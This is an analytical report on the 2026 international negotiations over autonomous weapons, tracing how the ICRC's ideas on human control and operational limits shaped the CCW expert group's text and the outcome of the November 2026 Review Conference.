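According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained further at the September session what counts as a human choice of target. A weapon sent against "a specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, can fall outside the category of autonomous weapons if the people planning the attack chose that group themselves. The weapon is still autonomous if they named only a class of target and it determines which objects to strike. On this reading, a shell that searches an area for any armoured vehicle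 is an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC always held. The exception for a specific group resembles the American directive's treatment of semi-autonomous weapons.

The December text also contains most of the elements of human control that the ICRC had listed, and uses the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for them. A human has to assess the legal obligations. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly through limits on the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. States should test the weapons, train their users and keep individuals accountable.

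The text is weaker on intervention than the ICRC's 2021 recommendation. States should make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" build in a mechanism that makes it destroy or neutralise itself. A munition that nobody can recall would meet this condition if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran out. The text is also thin on what users should know about the place they send the weapon to, which was Article 36's main concern. It covers what they should know about the weapon itself much more thoroughly. The measures for control are only recommendations, which states "should" follow.

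Predictability and reliability, the first two elements on the ICRC's 2016 list, do not appear by name in the December text, but both were in the July 2026 draft. The July draft omitted a measure in the December text that called on states to restrict these weapons to "military objects". The ICRC asked the group to add a restriction to military objectives by nature and a ban on weapons that target people, but it regarded the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations without them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) took much the same position, urging states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form and leave the missing prohibition to the negotiations.

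### How much of this came from the ICRC

The ICRC offered delegates its summary of the Geneva meeting at the first CCW session and circulated the "Views" paper at the third. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the ICRC's August 2026 submission among the official working papers for the GGE. The negotiating text cites no sources, so it does not show whether this material persuaded delegates.

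Similar wording is better evidence of influence, but it is weak evidence in the case of the definition. Sixteen months before the Geneva meeting, the Pentagon's directive already described weapons that "select and engage" targets, and the GGE uses the American verb "engage" rather than the ICRC's "attack". By 2014 similar definitions were in common use, and the GGE would probably have arrived at its own without the ICRC meetings.

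The idea of meaningful human control also came from outside the ICRC. Article 36 was already pressing it on CCW delegates in 2013, UNIDIR published its own analysis in 2014, and about 40 campaigners attended the first CCW meeting to press for a ban. The ICRC brought these ideas to officials who might have discounted them if they had heard them from campaigners, and it published Moyes's argument in its own report. That may have helped, but nobody can measure how much.

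The case that the meetings influenced the talks is strongest for the operational limits. The ICRC drew its list of limits from the study of missile defences, torpedoes and loitering munitions such as the Harpy, then repeated it to governments in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The December 2025 text contains limits on target, duration and area in similar terms. Others also contributed, as Moyes had argued at Versoix that area and duration determine how much a commander can know, and SIPRI worked on the 2020 study of the same limits. The negotiators may well have taken the list from the ICRC's 2021 position without reading the reports of the two meetings.

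Participants' own accounts add little evidence of the meetings' influence. While the GGE was working on its final text, a delegate of Panama recalled that the defence of human control had led to the group's creation ten years earlier, according to a United Nations transcript. She credited the people who had defended the idea but didn't name the ICRC or its meetings. Reaching Critical Will's account of the first CCW meeting doesn't mention the ICRC.

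So the meetings probably affected the content of the limits more than the decision to have any. The timing of the sentence about the weapon's life cycle also suggests the ICRC's influence, but it is part of a non-binding principle and requires very little.

### Why some states resist a treaty

Russia and the United States are among the states that argue existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. If the rules on distinction and proportionality already forbid unlawful attacks with any weapon, a new treaty would either repeat them or prohibit attacks that are otherwise lawful. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States also argued that automated identification and guidance could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, so a rule against autonomy might lead to more deaths. Russia argued in 2019 that each state should decide what form human control takes.

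Turkey gave its reasons at the September 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript. It was willing to join the consensus on the understanding that the words "control" and "human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not want a new text to bind it indirectly to that treaty's rules. It also wanted to protect its arms research and ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. It believed the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

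Some of these concerns are easy to answer. The ICRC does not ask for constant direct control either, and a state can decline to join a new protocol, as Turkey declined to join the earlier one. The objection to vagueness is more serious, because a government that accepted a duty of "meaningful" control today could not know which of its weapons a court or an ally would later condemn. The GGE responded by dropping "meaningful" and listing practical measures instead. Not everyone was happy with this change, and one side event at the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

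Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules do not specify how much a commander must know, over what area or for how long, and that national reviews leave each government to judge its own weapons. Some states also fear an accountability gap, in which no person answers for a violation by an autonomous weapon, and think new rules are needed to close it, since IHL places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. Part of the ICRC's objection is moral, and the argument that machines may become more accurate than soldiers does not answer it. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology" (Foulkes, 2026, *Killer robots*).

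### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly asked states to agree on a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the obvious place to start negotiations. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, called on governments to act at once to keep human control of force "meaningful", a word the GGE had dropped.

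Around the midpoint of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The count is the campaign's own, but Ziegler (2026) also reports, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, that nearly 100 countries spoke for negotiations. Under the consensus rule, this was not enough. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up its Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

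The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under IHL, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. Politico, as cited by Stanciuc, reports that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the decision a mandate to begin drafting and a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The two reactions are compatible because governments can spend two years drafting an instrument without committing to make it binding.

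Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had wanted more, but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Germany had supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, and France a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. If governments settle on the French model, the limits on area, duration and number of engagements will probably be in the non-binding part, because the GGE has already drafted them as things states "should" do.
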